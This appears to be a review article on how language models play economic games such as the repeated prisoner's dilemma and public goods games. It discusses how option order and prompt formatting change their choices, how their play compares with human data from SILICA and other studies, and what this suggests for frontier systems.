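In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions without changing the words or payoffs lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to about 27%. Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation fell from 94% to about 54%.

A preference for the first option is only one possible cause. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias towards the letter A that remained when A came second. Researchers therefore need to vary the letters and the order separately. Affonso randomised both, but many studies randomise neither. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the options were always A and B, in that order, and the researchers list this as an unresolved question.

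Changes to what the models were told, such as a selfish personality, a moral framing or a shorter memory, had more frequent effects, shifting behaviour in 56 of SILICA's 111 usable comparisons. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. These effects are less worrying than an effect of order alone, because a change of content can be a good reason to play differently.

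Some rewordings fall between the two. Nakajima had GPT-4.1 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and reworded and moved the sentence in the prompt that gave the chance of another round. The probability stayed the same, but first-round cooperation rose from 0 to 37 out of 40 choices. The experiment can't show whether the new wording or the new position was responsible.

### The May 2026 robustness audit

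Ye and colleagues compared prose with bullet lists to support their argument that researchers should check for formatting effects before drawing conclusions. These effects can be large. When GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperates, it earned 2 points more per round if a table described its personality than if a paragraph did. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. Changing only the layout, from paragraph to table, took GPT-5.2 from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting.

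Testing a single model can also mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 changed by only about 1 point when the researchers swapped prose for a list, so anyone who checked only that model would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. An experiment that explores what might happen needs a few variations of the prompt, one that claims to explain why needs more, and one that informs policy needs the most. This seems right for matrix games too, where an extra version of a prompt is easy to run.

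### Where people and models start and finish

SILICA also compares the models with people round by round. Bin Tareaf set a margin for each comparison in advance and counted a match only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay within it. For contributions to a public good, the margin was 10 percentage points either way.

In the first round, eight of 11 models matched the human average of about half the endowment. By the tenth, none did:

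| Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. Many people contribute as long as others do, and give less as the group's contributions fall. The contributions of a simple program based on that behaviour fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern than those of any of the models.

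Even the first-round matches are weak evidence of similarity. Qwen3-14B gave half in every run, and half is an obvious default. A human average of half can come from some people giving everything and others nothing, and comparing averages can't distinguish this from everyone giving half.

In SILICA, a player could spend 1 point to take 3 from another player. Punishment of this kind raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same.

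In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's average cooperation rate fell within the 20–50% range that Bin Tareaf took from human studies. Most models cooperated far more, and two hardly cooperated at all. The closest match to human play in any game was Qwen3-32B's distribution of requests in the 11–20 game. In that game, the Qwen3 models came steadily closer to the human distribution as they got larger. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could better recall of the single well-known paper that the human distribution comes from.

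### People react to changing partners

In October 2026, Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. In the 2022 human experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partner kept changing, as theory would suggest.

Most of the models did not react this way. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi Mini MoE's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

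The experiment only loosely copied the human one. In the condition with changing partners, the model was told that its opponent would change, but it played against a single agent with no memory. The model also lost its record of the opponent's moves in this condition, so the two conditions differed in more than the partner. The cooperative option, blue, always came first, so Qwen's perfect score could come from a preference for the first option.

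Newer and larger models do seem to react to changing partners. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, players earned much less with changing partners than with a fixed one, even though they could see part of each new partner's record. The researchers had instructed the models to maximise their points, which may have made the models more responsive to the difference.

### From small open models to frontier systems

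The SILICA models are much weaker than current frontier systems, and Bin Tareaf turned off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Their failures to adjust to changed payoffs are the results least likely to carry over to frontier systems. The newer commercial models that de Melo and colleagues tested always cooperated in the harmony game, as the payoffs required, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record on *GENSTRAT* suggests that the best models can also work out how to play unfamiliar games well.

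Sensitivity to wording and order extends to larger models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which are much larger than any model in SILICA, both reversed their behaviour after changes that did not affect the payoffs. The six recent models Foster tested also nearly always picked the first option, but their game was symmetrical and neither action was better, so the order acted as a tie-breaker. Frontier models may be much less sensitive to order when one action clearly earns more.

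Frontier models probably also match human play poorly, but for different reasons. SILICA's models mostly failed to reduce their contributions over time. Larger non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, also kept contributing in the 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. A frontier model that reasons well may instead differ from human averages by playing closer to the equilibrium. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites a 2024 study of the ultimatum game in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to the human results.

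The paid-refusal game would be a useful test of a frontier model because the experimenter can change the right answer by changing the payment for refusing. If the payment rose from 40 to 45, a model that calculates should start refusing offers of 40, while one that repeats a human threshold should not. Testing nine offers in twenty games each would take only 180 short answers for each payment.
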